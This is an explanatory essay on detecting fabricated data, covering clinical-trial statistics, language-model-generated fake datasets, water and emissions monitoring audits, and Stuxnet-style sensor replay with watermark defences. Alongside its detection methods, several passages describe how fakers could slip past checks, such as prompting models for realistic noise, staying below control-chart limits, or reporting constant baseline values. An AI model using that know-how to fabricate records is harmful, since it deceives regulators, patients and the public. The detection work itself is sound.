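John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, applies similar reasoning to medicine. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so chance alone should explain any difference in age or weight between the groups before treatment. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and each group has 50 patients, the groups' average ages should typically differ by about 2.4 years.

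Carlisle's method calculates how surprising the difference between groups is for each baseline variable, then combines the results into one probability for the trial. Suppose two groups differ in each of five variables by only a tenth of the typical amount. The chance of agreement that close is 8% for one variable, and the combined probability for five independent variables is about 1 in 1,200.

The method has exposed serious fraud. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) recounts that Carlisle's 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials prompted an investigation and 172 retractions. The method is much weaker as a general screen. Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) tested 5,087 trials, of which journals had retracted 72. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the method flagged only eight of the retracted trials,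 along with 82 unretracted ones. Some retractions were for reasons other than fabrication, such as missing ethical approval, so these counts don't give a true miss rate.

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal. He found false data in 73 of them, but 61 of those 73 had baseline tables that passed at a threshold of 1 in 100.

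Most of the discoveries came from spreadsheets of individual patients' data. Carlisle found false data in 44% of the 153 trials that supplied a spreadsheet and in 2% of the rest. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of having spreadsheets, because at first he requested them only from suspicious trials, and his definition of false data included incorrect calculations. But the spreadsheets contained evidence that no summary table could show. In one, he noticed copied blocks of patients only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight.

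### Last digits and radiation counts

One of Carlisle's trials failed a simpler test. It reported 32 proportions, such as 26 patients out of 100, and every numerator was even. If odd and even numerators were equally likely, the chance of all 32 being even would be about 1 in 4 billion.

Digit tests examine the part of a number that the measured quantity should barely influence. If genuine readings spread over many recording steps, each last digit should be about equally common, but people who invent numbers favour some digits. The test works only if the standard deviation is at least about four steps. Genuine readings from a cold store at 4.0 degrees with noise of 0.10, logged to a tenth of a degree, would end mostly in 9, 0 or 1. Digit tests are therefore of little use on the steadiest signals.

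Counts of random events offer another test because their spread is predictable. They follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so counts that average 100 have a standard deviation of 10. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013) applies this to counts that biologists make in threes. Someone who wants an average of 100 may write down 100, then add one number above it and one below. By a rough calculation, three genuine counts around 100 include their own rounded average only about one time in seven, so a notebook in which most sets do needs an explanation.

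The best-known dispute over such evidence involved Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who published a paper in 1986 with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and others. Official investigations followed after a junior colleague, Margot O'Toole, could not reproduce some of the results. In 1994 the US Office of Research Integrity found Imanishi-Kari guilty of misconduct, partly because of statistical analyses of radiation counts in her notebooks. An appeals panel cleared her in 1996.

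Bohossian (2006), in *A Case of Scientific Fraud*, groups those analyses into correlation between successive counts, the fit of the counts to mixtures of Poisson distributions, and the distribution of digits. All three depend on a model of what honest notebooks look like, but honest notebooks can depart from that model. A person who rounds counts by hand inconsistently leaves uneven digits, and neighbouring samples can have correlated counts because their contents are similar.

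Imanishi-Kari appealed, and the statistician Terence Speed acted as an expert in her defence. In 1996 an appeals panel concluded that the evidence did not establish misconduct. The panel also considered forensic and scientific evidence, so its decision was not based on the statistics alone. But the case shows why a digit test needs comparison records that honest people made with the same instrument and the same habits of copying and rounding.

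### Innocent explanations for close agreement

The formula for n readings assumes a normal distribution. For other distributions, the standard deviation varies by a fraction of roughly ½√((k − 1)/n), where k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the variance. A normal distribution has a k of 3, while values spread evenly over a fixed range have a k of 1.8, which reduces the variation for 15 readings from about 18% to 12%. With evenly spread values, the agreement in the hot sauce experiment would have about a 3% chance of occurring instead of 1.3%. Simonsohn addressed this problem by drawing samples from the raw data and by checking that other researchers using similar tasks had obtained much more varied standard deviations.

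Rounding also makes standard deviations agree more closely. Simonsohn and Carlisle allow for this in their simulations, but no adjustment helps if rounding has removed the noise, as with the cold-store temperatures logged to half a degree.

Correlated variables are a more serious problem for Carlisle's method. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so two groups that happen to match in weight will often match in blood pressure too. *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* criticises an earlier investigation for dismissing this effect. In the example with five variables, a correlation of 0.4 between the scores the method combines would raise the probability from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 40.

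Klang and Olsson measured how much this matters in a sample of 568 published trials. Groups were suspiciously similar in 7.9% of the trials, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between variables, the figure fell to 3.3%, so ordinary correlation could explain the entire excess. The same assumption reduced the share of trials whose groups were too different only from 18.3% to 13.7%, so correlation could not explain those results. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could account for about a fifth of the extreme results in each direction.

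*Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* avoids the assumption of independence by comparing suspect trials with a large collection of authentic ones. This works well if the collection really is authentic and its variables are correlated in a similar way to those in the suspect trials.

Tausk (2022) adds in *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* that investigators often run several tests on many papers. Anyone who tested 10,000 honest papers would expect one or two to look as unlikely as Sanna's. To guard against this, Simonsohn repeated the analysis on the same author's other papers before suspecting misconduct. He also recommends contacting authors privately, giving them time to respond, and reporting any remaining suspicion only to bodies that can investigate.

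Even a very small probability does not prove intent to deceive. Carlisle's method gave a large trial called PREDIMED a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and its authors retracted the paper. Carlisle nevertheless lists it as the only one of his earlier discoveries not caused by deceit. Tausk also objects that the method often detects typing errors and seems to have little power to detect real fraud.

### Data made by language models

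Simonsohn's tests detect a mistake that people make but random-number generators don't. If a program draws 15 independent values for each group from a normal distribution, the groups' standard deviations automatically vary by the expected 19%.

Language models can write such programs, but they do worse when they write the numbers themselves. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions. The median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions, and the best passed on 40%. In another task, six models described people whose heights were supposed to have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The actual standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 centimetres. By the rule of 6.9/D, a variance check on about 30 heights would detect even the model that came closest.

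Zhao and colleagues note that people normally have the model write code instead. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers this way. It also notes that the code often specifies a seed, the starting number that determines the whole random sequence. Two fake records made with the same seed and the same order of draws would contain the same noise. An investigator could find the copy by subtracting the smooth part of each record, much as a correlation search would find disguised copies of pellet measurements.

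In 2023, Taloni and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the first widely noticed fake trial dataset from a language model. In a follow-up, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for fictional eye studies and ran 304 forensic tests on them. They found 103 signs of fabrication, including patients whose names did not match their sex, clinic visits at weekends, repetitive last digits and almost no correlation between related variables. They then built a customised version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding such errors. In 304 tests on its 12 datasets, they found only 14 signs, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. Honest data would produce about as many signs if each test had a 5% false alarm rate.

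Fakers can also start from published summaries. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* found that GPT-4o's data closely matched a real surgical dataset when the prompt included that dataset's summary statistics.

Data can also be tested against physical laws. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared a real short-circuit experiment with data generated by scripts that a language model wrote. In the real data, resistance differed by about 0.006 ohms from the value implied by voltage and current, because each measurement has its own noise. In the generated data, the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error. The scripts had evidently calculated one quantity from the others.

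Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models fundamentally cannot generate valid data for unfamiliar experiments. The missing noise is poor evidence for such a broad claim, since a faker who knows about this test can ask for separate noise in each column. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) got much more convincing data from ChatGPT by asking for noise, sudden jumps and other imperfections.

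They also had ChatGPT imitate the noise of a lock-in amplifier, a common laboratory instrument. ChatGPT split a real recording into its component frequencies, then built a new signal with the same frequency spectrum. This reproduces the spread and much of how each reading depends on earlier ones. But signals with identical spectra have identical standard deviations, so Simonsohn's check would immediately expose a faker who made ten recordings from one original this way. The faker could avoid this by using the spectrum only as a guide and letting the strength of each frequency vary at random.

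Frolov and Kravchenko doubt that statistical tests will be enough, and a detector trained on one model's output can perform worse on the next model's. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, report this drop for fabricated tables in research papers. Frolov and Kravchenko propose that researchers share all their primary data, which can mean thousands of files with timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings. When the two researchers asked ChatGPT for long, consistent series, it lost track of its own changes.

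One of their reasons, that gigabytes of data do not fit in a model's working memory, is weak, because a program can write the files without the model reading them. Simulating a complicated device consistently over months of changing experiments is harder. Someone faking a steady signal does not face that difficulty. A year of readings from a cold store may be little more than a constant, some noise and the effect of an occasional open door, so publishing every reading offers much less protection there than in a quantum physics laboratory.

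## Flat readings in drinking water and smokestack records

Every month, American water treatment plants send state officials a form with readings taken by the plants' own staff. Three important ones are turbidity (how cloudy the water is), pH (how acidic it is) and the chlorine left in the water after treatment. In a well-run plant all three hardly change, so an operator who skips a test can easily guess the result. The Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), searched for such guesses across the country. Its *EPA Procedures to Ensure Drinking Water Data Integrity* (1995) describes how auditors picked out readings that were too steady.

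These readings are most valuable when they change. In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's water affected more than 370,000 people. The plant's staff had honestly reported high turbidity, and an EPA health official told auditors that those readings were a good indication that microbes had passed through the filters. In Walkerton, Canada, operators did not measure chlorine daily and made false entries in the daily records. A public inquiry's *Summary of the Report* concluded that daily measurements at one well would very likely have made an outbreak in the town substantially smaller.

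### The 1995 audit

The auditors studied systems that supply communities year-round from rivers, lakes and reservoirs. They had already examined all 452 such systems in six Midwestern states in 1994. For the rest of the continental United States, they used a random sample of 271 of the 4,417 systems.

The auditors read monthly reports from 1991 to 1994, looking mainly for turbidity, chlorine and pH readings that changed very little or not at all over several consecutive months. They also looked for other obvious patterns, correction fluid and pre-printed forms. They did not use a numerical threshold, so other people reading the same forms might have picked different systems.

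The auditors questioned the data of 94 systems and asked the states, through the EPA's regional offices, to follow up. They accepted the data of 46 systems because state officials had visited or contacted them and could give a reasonable explanation. They classified another 28 as "invalid", meaning that faulty equipment or poor training had produced bad data. The auditors did not prove that anyone at the remaining 20 had lied, but they called these systems "potentially falsified" because the states' explanations had not convinced them and they had no evidence of an innocent error.

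| Auditors' judgement | Random sample (271) | Midwestern systems (452) | Projected share of all 4,869 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable at first | 52 | 42 | 18.3% |
| Invalid or potentially falsified after follow-up | 34 | 14 | 11.6% |
| Potentially falsified | 14 | 6 | 4.8% |

The auditors calculated the first two percentages by scaling the sample up to 4,417 systems, adding the Midwestern cases and dividing by the total. The third follows from the same method. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 15% for the second figure and 2.5% to 7% for the third. The 48 systems, most of them small, served about 140,000 people in total.

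The 4.8% figure could be too high, since nobody proved those cases, or too low, since an operator who invented varied numbers would have passed. The auditors acknowledged that they had looked only for obvious cases. They also found that the rate of bad data was four times as high in the national sample as in the Midwest. Real differences between states could explain this, but the auditors may also have applied their criterion more strictly the second time.

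Flatness produced many false alarms as a test for fabrication. By the auditors' own count, about half of the systems they questioned had reported accurate data, and at most 20 of the 94 had falsified anything. Some of the clearances are doubtful, because most relied on explanations from state officials, who generally did not believe that falsification was widespread.

### Why honest readings can be flat

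Water treatment is designed to remove variation. A river may turn muddy after rain, but good filters remove nearly all the particles, and operators adjust the dose to keep the chlorine level constant. The remaining variation can be smaller than the smallest increment recorded.

The auditors visited 15 of the 94 systems, all but one unannounced. They inspected the equipment and original records and watched operators run tests. Six systems seemed to be reporting accurately. One of the six had reported a turbidity of 0.02 units, which is extremely clear water, from September 1991 to March 1992. Its continuous monitor shut the plant down automatically when turbidity or chlorine reached a preset limit, and the auditors' own tests gave similar results.

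Another of the six had reported a chlorine level of 0.8 milligrams per litre for 20 months. The operator matched the colour of treated samples by eye against a colour wheel and rounded to the nearest tenth. The auditors accepted this explanation after their own tests roughly agreed with the reported level. But if the operator took one reading a day, the run contained about 600 readings. Even if the true average was exactly 0.8, independent readings would have had to vary by less than about 2% to have a 1 in 20 chance of all rounding to 0.8. The operator could still have been honest, because someone who expects to see 0.8 on a colour wheel may keep seeing it. The auditors' tests would have agreed with a copied value too, so they couldn't settle the matter.

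The visits confirmed a problem at nine systems. An operator in Oregon had reported a pH of 6.5 on every day but one for 11 months, although the system's instrument could only measure from 6.8 to 8.2. The operator explained that the 6.5 came from a home hot-tub kit. The operator measured pH and temperature on the first day of each month and copied those values to the remaining days, as instructed when hired. The copied values were fabricated because no one had taken a measurement on those days, even though the auditors classified the case as invalid rather than falsified.

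A water system in North Carolina reported a pH of 8.4 almost every day for more than three years. Its operators measured pH by holding a colour wheel with shades of green up to a window that had evergreen trees outside. When the system bought a pH meter in March 1995, the readings began to fluctuate. Some of the variation may have been noise from the new meter, but it showed that a working meter there would not give 8.4 every day.

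A Tennessee water system had reported 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre for over two years at three places: above the filter, at the plant's outlet and in the pipes leading to customers. Chlorine reacts as water travels, so equal levels at all three places would be suspicious even on a single day. A state official had previously found operators there asleep or watching television.

### Comparing reports with laboratory records

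A plant's monthly report copies results from its daily logs and bench sheets, where staff write them down as they test. The auditors recommended checking the reports against these original records. Only four of the 44 states they reviewed had a formal procedure for finding invalid or falsified data.

This kind of comparison exposed Fred Kirker, who analysed samples at the treatment plants in Mt. Orab, Ohio, and reported the results to the state. According to the EPA, laboratory records showed that he had covered up illegal levels of faecal bacteria in wastewater. He had changed some real results and invented others for samples that did not exist. The comparison worked only because the laboratory still had the original records and Kirker had not falsified them.

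Investigators can also check whether a measurement was possible. *Laboratory Fraud and Improper Laboratory Practice*, a set of slides by EPA officials Nichols and Bahney, describes a case in Stover, Missouri. The town's superintendent certified that he had collected water samples to test for lead and copper, but one of the locations was vacant and had no water.

Nichols and Bahney list identical data and data that are "too perfect" among the signs of fraud. They use "drylabbing" to mean reporting results for samples that nobody analysed, by inventing the data or copying them from another sample. Routine laboratory assessments are not designed to detect drylabbing. Nichols writes that these visits are cooperative and that assessors assume the laboratory has nothing to hide.

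Suspicious patterns seldom lead to court. In response to the 1995 audit, the head of the EPA's water office said that criminal investigators often declined cases of possible falsification because such cases were not a high priority.

### Testing runs of identical values

Flat-line tests automate the auditors' search for readings that do not change. In the method that Kaffashzadeh proposed to replace fixed rules, a run of t identical values has probability

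P = p^(t − 1),

where p is the chance that the next reading repeats the last one. If the repeated value is close to the long-term average, p is the chance that normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s√(1 − φ²) stays within half a recording step of zero. Here s is the spread of the readings and φ is the correlation between neighbouring ones.

Suppose a plant's daily turbidity averages 0.10 units, with a spread of 0.01 and a day-to-day correlation of 0.8. A 30-day run of identical readings can be nearly impossible or almost certain, depending on how finely the plant records them.

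| Recording step | Chance that the next reading repeats | Chance of 30 identical readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60% | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.02 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 99.997% | 99.9% |

Correlation between daily readings matters almost as much. If they were independent, the chance in the first row would fall to about 1 in a trillion.

Kaffashzadeh does not recommend a universal threshold. The organisation that collects the data might reject runs with a probability below 1 in 10,000 and have a person check the less extreme ones. Someone combining data from many stations could reject anything below 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 100, because losing a few good readings would matter less. Ten days of temperatures from a coastal station in Tasmania contained 18 runs, most with a probability above 20%.

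Gaps in the data can cause false alarms. In ozone readings from Azusa, California, a missing value separated two groups of identical readings. Software that ignored the gap would have joined them into a run of eight, which has a probability of about 1 in 4 million.

The method is weakest when someone has fabricated the entire record, because it removes the runs and then estimates the average, spread and correlation from the remaining data. In the Oregon pH record, removing the runs would have left at most one reading. An overseer would have to estimate the spread of genuine readings from other data, such as readings taken after the plant bought a new meter.

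Another approach is to compare the readings with something that should have changed them. In 1991 the EPA's regional office for Wyoming used a computer model to analyse four years of turbidity reports from 41 water systems. The model checked for too little daily variation, unusual seasonal patterns, and turbidity that did not fit the rainfall. Four systems looked suspicious on two of the three factors. The inspector general's auditors recommended considering the model for the EPA's new national database, but the water office said it couldn't commit to this because of its budget.

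The same idea works for smokestacks, where continuous emission monitors measure pollutants in the gas. *Typical Problems and Intelligent Recognition of Flue Gas Continuous Emissions Monitoring* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends alarms for long periods of constant values at Chinese factories, and investigations when production changes substantially but the emission readings do not. It also helps to compare the readings with the factory's electricity use, its use of gas-cleaning chemicals, and readings from another stack that serves an identical process.

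A flat reading during a change in production is much better evidence of a problem than a flat reading on its own. But the comparison works only if the faker does not control both the readings and the production records. Cao and colleagues describe neural networks that predicted a gas-fired power plant's nitrogen oxide emissions from eight other measurements, with a difference of only 0.14% between predicted and actual values. An overseer could use such a model to find false readings, but a plant could also use it to invent readings that fit the rest of its data.

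### A steady gas that reveals leaks

American coal plants have a financial reason to under-report pollution. Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant needs an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, and it can sell the allowances it doesn't use. If outside air leaks into the tube that carries gas to the monitor, it dilutes the sample, so the measured concentration of every pollutant is too low. Carbon dioxide is a better indicator of such a leak than sulphur dioxide, which varies with the sulphur in the coal. Carbon dioxide is much steadier as long as the boiler runs at about the same power.

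EPA's *Control Chart Methodology for Detecting Under-reported Emissions* (2016) describes how the agency used this steadiness. A control chart plots measurements over time, with limits that show how far they normally vary. The EPA took these steps every quarter:

1. It found the range of power output in which the plant ran most often, and used only readings from that range. If this was one of the two lowest ranges, where output is often unstable, it did not apply the method.
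2. It averaged the carbon dioxide readings for each day that had at least six valid hourly values, leaving out any substitute values.
3. It calculated a baseline average and standard deviation from the first 30 days after the monitor's last accuracy audit, in which testers compare it with an independent method. If fewer than 15 of those days had a daily average, it did not make a chart.
4. It set limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline average. If the standard deviation was less than 0.16 percentage points of carbon dioxide, it used 0.16 instead to avoid false alarms.
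5. It treated the data as suspect when at least seven daily averages in a row fell below the lower limit.

The EPA also charted the flow of gas and the heat going into the boiler. These charts helped distinguish a leak in the monitor's sampling equipment from a change in the plant's operation or a leak in its ducts. The agency recommended that plants make their own charts and investigate any reading more than two standard deviations from the baseline.

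Suppose the baseline is 12% carbon dioxide and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the lower limit is 11.52%. Air contains almost no carbon dioxide, so a leak that makes up 7% of the sample lowers the average reading to 11.16%. If the daily variations are independent, the chart will flag this leak after about a week and a 5% leak after about three weeks on average. A 3% leak lowers the average reading only to 11.64%, and seven days in a row below the limit would take more than a century to occur by chance. Someone could therefore keep reported pollution 3% too low without triggering the chart. The accuracy audits, usually done once or twice a year, would have to find the leak.

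Requiring seven consecutive days makes false alarms from random variation extremely rare. False alarms are more likely to come from lasting changes, such as a different type of coal. The baseline is also imprecise, because a standard deviation estimated from only 15 daily averages is typically off by about 19%, as with the groups of 15 people in the hot sauce experiment.

The chart can't detect that someone has replaced the carbon dioxide readings with a constant equal to the baseline, because such a record never falls below the limit. The 0.16 minimum also prevents an unusually small standard deviation from tightening the limits, whereas a variance check would flag it. An overseer worried about fabrication as well as leaks would need both the chart and a variance check.

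Passing automated checks also reveals little about how a monitor was installed and maintained. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) examined 77 randomly chosen power plant units and recalculated the results of more than 231,000 daily calibration tests, in which a monitor measures a gas of known concentration. In every case the reported data supported the reported pass or fail. This consistency doesn't rule out fabrication, because a falsifier can also write consistent records.

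Site visits can check more, but they were rare. Between January 2016 and June 2018, the EPA visited 16 of more than 1,000 facilities to audit their monitors, at roughly $7,500 to $11,500 per visit. The visits led to 50 recommendations, nearly all about problems the EPA could not have found remotely. Most of these concerned plans, maintenance logs and the rules for filling in missing data, so they are not evidence of widespread fraud.

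### Classifiers trained on known violators

Regulators make so few site visits that they need to choose them well. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Detection of Environmental Violators*, trained a machine-learning classifier to help Chinese inspectors decide which sites to visit. A classifier learns from labelled examples which features distinguish one group from another. Li, a co-author of the study, gives a plainer account of it in *Using AI to Identify Fraudulent Environmental Reporting*.

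The team analysed 18 months of emission data from more than 7,000 factories. They calculated what share of each factory's record showed any of six warning signs: abnormally high or low pollution, zero pollution, incomplete data, unavailable data, pollution above the legal limit, and suspicious fluctuations. They chose these signs partly by interviewing regulators and specialists from monitor manufacturers.

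The labels came from a public database of factories that the authorities had punished for environmental violations. Most violators are never caught, so a factory missing from the database is not necessarily honest. Chang and colleagues therefore used positive and unlabelled learning, which treats the punished factories as known violators and the others as a mixture of violators and honest factories. But if inspectors mostly catch careless violators, the classifier will learn to find other careless violators.

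China's environment ministry tested the classifier by inspecting the five factories it ranked most suspicious. At a large steel manufacturer, inspectors found a hidden break in the monitor's intake that let in air and diluted the pollutants before they reached the sensor. The carbon dioxide chart is meant to detect the same kind of tampering at coal plants. Two other factories had replaced their monitors just before the inspection, possibly after a tip-off. A fourth could not explain its readings, and the fifth had recently upgraded its equipment, which reduced pollution.

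Inspectors confirmed falsification at only one of the five factories, though Li counts four as suspicious or fraudulent and calls this an impressive success rate. One confirmed case in five is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 72%, and the team did not send inspectors to a randomly chosen group for comparison. The test also can't show how many falsifiers the classifier missed, because nobody inspected the factories it ranked as honest.

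The classifier would probably miss many factories that fake a steady signal, because invented readings that are complete, moderate and fluctuate normally show none of its six warning signs. A factory can also show one of the signs by honestly reporting pollution above the limit. Li advises using the classifier only to choose which factories to inspect.

### Split samples at East Palestine

The EPA has been overseeing groundwater tests in East Palestine, Ohio, where a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in February 2023. In 2025 the agency used split samples to discover that a laboratory was reporting a chemical that was not present. A split sample is one sample divided between laboratories that cannot see each other's results. EPA's *What is split sampling?* defines the term a little more loosely, as several samples taken from the same place at the same time and sent to different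 laboratories.

The main contractor, Tetra Tech, had hired the laboratory ALS Houston to analyse groundwater. According to the EPA (2026), ALS Houston reported finding 2-butoxyethanol, a solvent used in paints and household cleaners. In September 2025 the agency noticed that these results did not match other laboratories' results for split samples. It stopped using ALS Houston's data and ordered further checks on the results from August, September and October.

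In December and January the EPA sent more samples to its own laboratory, and none contained the solvent. Tetra Tech told the agency in February 2026 that ALS Houston had altered measurements and had dismissed two analysts for not following its procedures. On 2 March the EPA announced that it had rejected ALS Houston's data and referred the matter to its inspector general. It said it had not used any of the false data in decisions about health or the clean-up.

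Split samples worked here because the false results differed from a steady true value of zero. If an analyst had skipped the tests and written "not detected" every time, the other laboratories' results would have matched. Falsifiers usually have more reason to make water look clean than contaminated. In June 2026 the chief executive of a Texas wastewater laboratory was among three people who admitted falsifying test data or helping others do so, according to the Justice Department's *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026).

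Suppose a laboratory fakes 20 results, and the overseer splits a random 10% of all samples with a second laboratory. The chance that the second laboratory tests at least one sample with a faked result is 88%. But if the water barely changes and 19 of the 20 faked results happen to be correct, the chance that it tests the one with the wrong result is only 10%. The first laboratory must also not know which samples the overseer has split, or it can test those properly and fake the others.

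Splitting more samples would help, but each split requires another analysis. A cheaper solution is for the overseer to add a known amount of the chemical to a few samples before sending them out, without telling the laboratory which ones. An analyst who writes "not detected" without running the test will then be wrong about all of those samples.

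## Replayed sensor readings and secret disturbances in control systems

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and hid the attack by showing operators old, normal readings. A year earlier, the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli had analysed this kind of replay in general terms and proposed a defence in which the overseer makes small, random disturbances to the process and checks that the readings show their effects.

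### How Stuxnet hid its attack

Natanz enriched uranium gas in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which even a small rise in gas pressure can damage. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the oldest known version of the Stuxnet worm, which took over the controllers that operated the centrifuges' valves. The worm first waited for the process to become steady, which could take about 30 days. Among other conditions, certain valves had to stay unchanged for 300 snapshots in a row and most pressures had to be in the expected range.

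The worm then saved the sensor values once a second for 21 seconds and replayed them while it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. Its code allowed the pressure to reach five times the normal level. One attack could last about two hours, long enough to repeat the 21-second loop roughly 350 times.

Anyone with a second-by-second log could have found such a loop by comparing the log with a copy of itself shifted by 21 seconds. The same method reveals copied blocks in the Sellafield spreadsheets. But an attacker can avoid exact repeats by making a longer recording.

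A later version attacked the centrifuges' speed and, contrary to common belief, did not replay recorded data (Langner, 2013, *To Kill a Centrifuge*). It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Meanwhile it suspended the controller's normal program, so the memory that a display would read kept the last values from before the attack. The frozen values looked right without a recording because the speed is constant in normal operation. Langner thinks staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. It is unclear how much damage either version did.

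### Why a replay passes the usual detector

Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares these attacks to intruders replaying security video. The attacker in the 2009 analysis can read and replace every sensor value and send harmful commands, but doesn't need to know how the process works. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, set out the mathematics with a linear model of the process, which engineers call the plant:

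x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

Here x is the plant's true state at step k, such as the air and wall temperatures in a cold store. The command u might be the cooling power, and y is the set of sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state carries over to the next step, B describes how commands change the state, and C describes how the state appears in the readings. The terms w and v are random noise in the plant and the sensors.

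A Kalman filter estimates the state. At each step it uses the model to predict the next reading, then corrects its estimate by the difference between the actual and predicted readings, multiplied by a fixed matrix, K. The controller multiplies the estimate by another matrix, L, to compute the next command.

The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction. If the model is right and the readings are genuine, the residuals are independent noise with a known spread. A chi-squared detector squares the most recent residuals, divides each square by the residual's normal variance and adds up the results. With one sensor and a window of ten genuine readings, the total averages 10 and exceeds 29.6 about once in 1,000 windows.

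A replay passes this test because the filter has processed the same readings before. When the attacker recorded them, they produced ordinary residuals. During the replay the filter starts from a different estimate, but it applies the same rule to the same numbers. At every step, the gap between its present prediction and its original one is multiplied by the matrix

(A + BL)(I − KC),

where I is the identity matrix. If this matrix is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication shrinks any gap to zero, the residuals soon become the same numbers as in the original recording. The detector then raises alarms no more often than it does for honest data. If the matrix is unstable, the gap grows and the detection rate approaches 100%.

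Suppose the two factors are 0.65 and 0.8 in a cold store with a single temperature. Each reading multiplies the gap by their product, 0.52, so a gap of half a degree falls below 0.02 degrees after five readings. With one state and one noisy sensor, a working controller and a Kalman filter always give a product smaller than 1, so the detector can detect the replay only in those first few readings. The product can be unstable in larger systems, but the overseer can't count on that.

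Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) point out in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* that recording sensor readings in steady state helps the attacker, because the old readings have the same statistics as the current ones.

### Adding a secret disturbance

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is now known as a physical watermark. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the overseer draws a secret random number, usually from a normal distribution with an average of zero so that it does not push the process in one direction.
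2. The overseer adds this number to the controller's command and sends the sum to the plant.
3. The Kalman filter uses the altered command in its prediction, which therefore includes the effect that the disturbance should have.
4. The detector compares the prediction with the readings.

In honest readings, the plant's response to the watermark cancels the predicted response and leaves ordinary noise. Replayed readings lack the response to the new watermark. If the attacker recorded them while an earlier watermark was running, they also contain a response that the filter doesn't expect. With m sensors, the average of the scaled squared residuals rises from m to

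m + 2 tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU),

where P is the normal covariance of the residuals, U describes how strongly the watermark disturbs the filter's estimate, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The 2 is there because the missing response and the outdated one contribute equally.

The watermark does the same job as a nonce, a number used once to show that a digital message is fresh, but the response to the watermark has to pass through the physical process.

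### How many readings the overseer needs

A simplified example shows how strong the watermark must be. Suppose the noise in successive readings is independent with standard deviation s, and the watermark shifts each reading by a random amount with standard deviation g × s. The overseer knows the size and direction of each shift.

For each reading, the overseer subtracts the value expected without a watermark, multiplies the result by the watermark's expected effect and adds up the products. In units of s², the total after n readings averages ng² for honest data and zero for a replay. Its standard deviation is about g√n in both cases, so the two averages are about g√n standard deviations apart.

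To wrongly flag only 0.1% of honest records, the overseer must set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations below the honest average. To miss only 10% of replays, it must also be 1.28 standard deviations above the replay average. Thus g√n must be 4.37, which gives

n ≈ 19/g².

| Watermark's effect compared with the noise (g) | Effect in a cold store with noise of 0.10 degrees | Readings needed when matching the known watermark | Readings needed when checking only the size of residuals |
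|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 degrees | 1,900 | 97,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 degrees | 480 | 6,400 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 degrees | 210 | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 degrees | 76 | 220 |

At one reading an hour, a watermark with g = 0.3 would expose a replay in about nine days, and one with g = 0.1 would take about 80 days.

The last column shows how much evidence an overseer loses by testing only whether the residuals have grown, as the basic chi-squared detector does. A faint watermark hardly changes the overall size of the residuals, but a test that uses the watermark sequence can detect it despite the noise. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a detector that uses the past watermark values as well as the residuals.

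For this test, the overseer needs to know only the disturbance and how the store responds to it. Unlike the test for a constant bias, it doesn't require a second source for the true temperature. The same calculation applies to readings that a faker invents with a random-number generator, because those readings also lack the response to the disturbance.

The detector needs unrounded readings, because a logger that records to the nearest half degree would seldom show a disturbance of 0.03 degrees.

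### The cost of disturbing the process

An optimal controller already chooses the best commands it can, so random additions make it perform worse. Engineers measure performance with a cost that penalises both deviations from the target and effort spent on control. According to Liu and colleagues, an independent random watermark with covariance Q increases this cost by

tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q],

where V is the price of control effort and S reflects the price of the deviations that a command causes later. The increase is proportional to the watermark's variance, and therefore to g². Since the number of readings is proportional to 1/g², detecting a replay in half the time doubles the extra cost.

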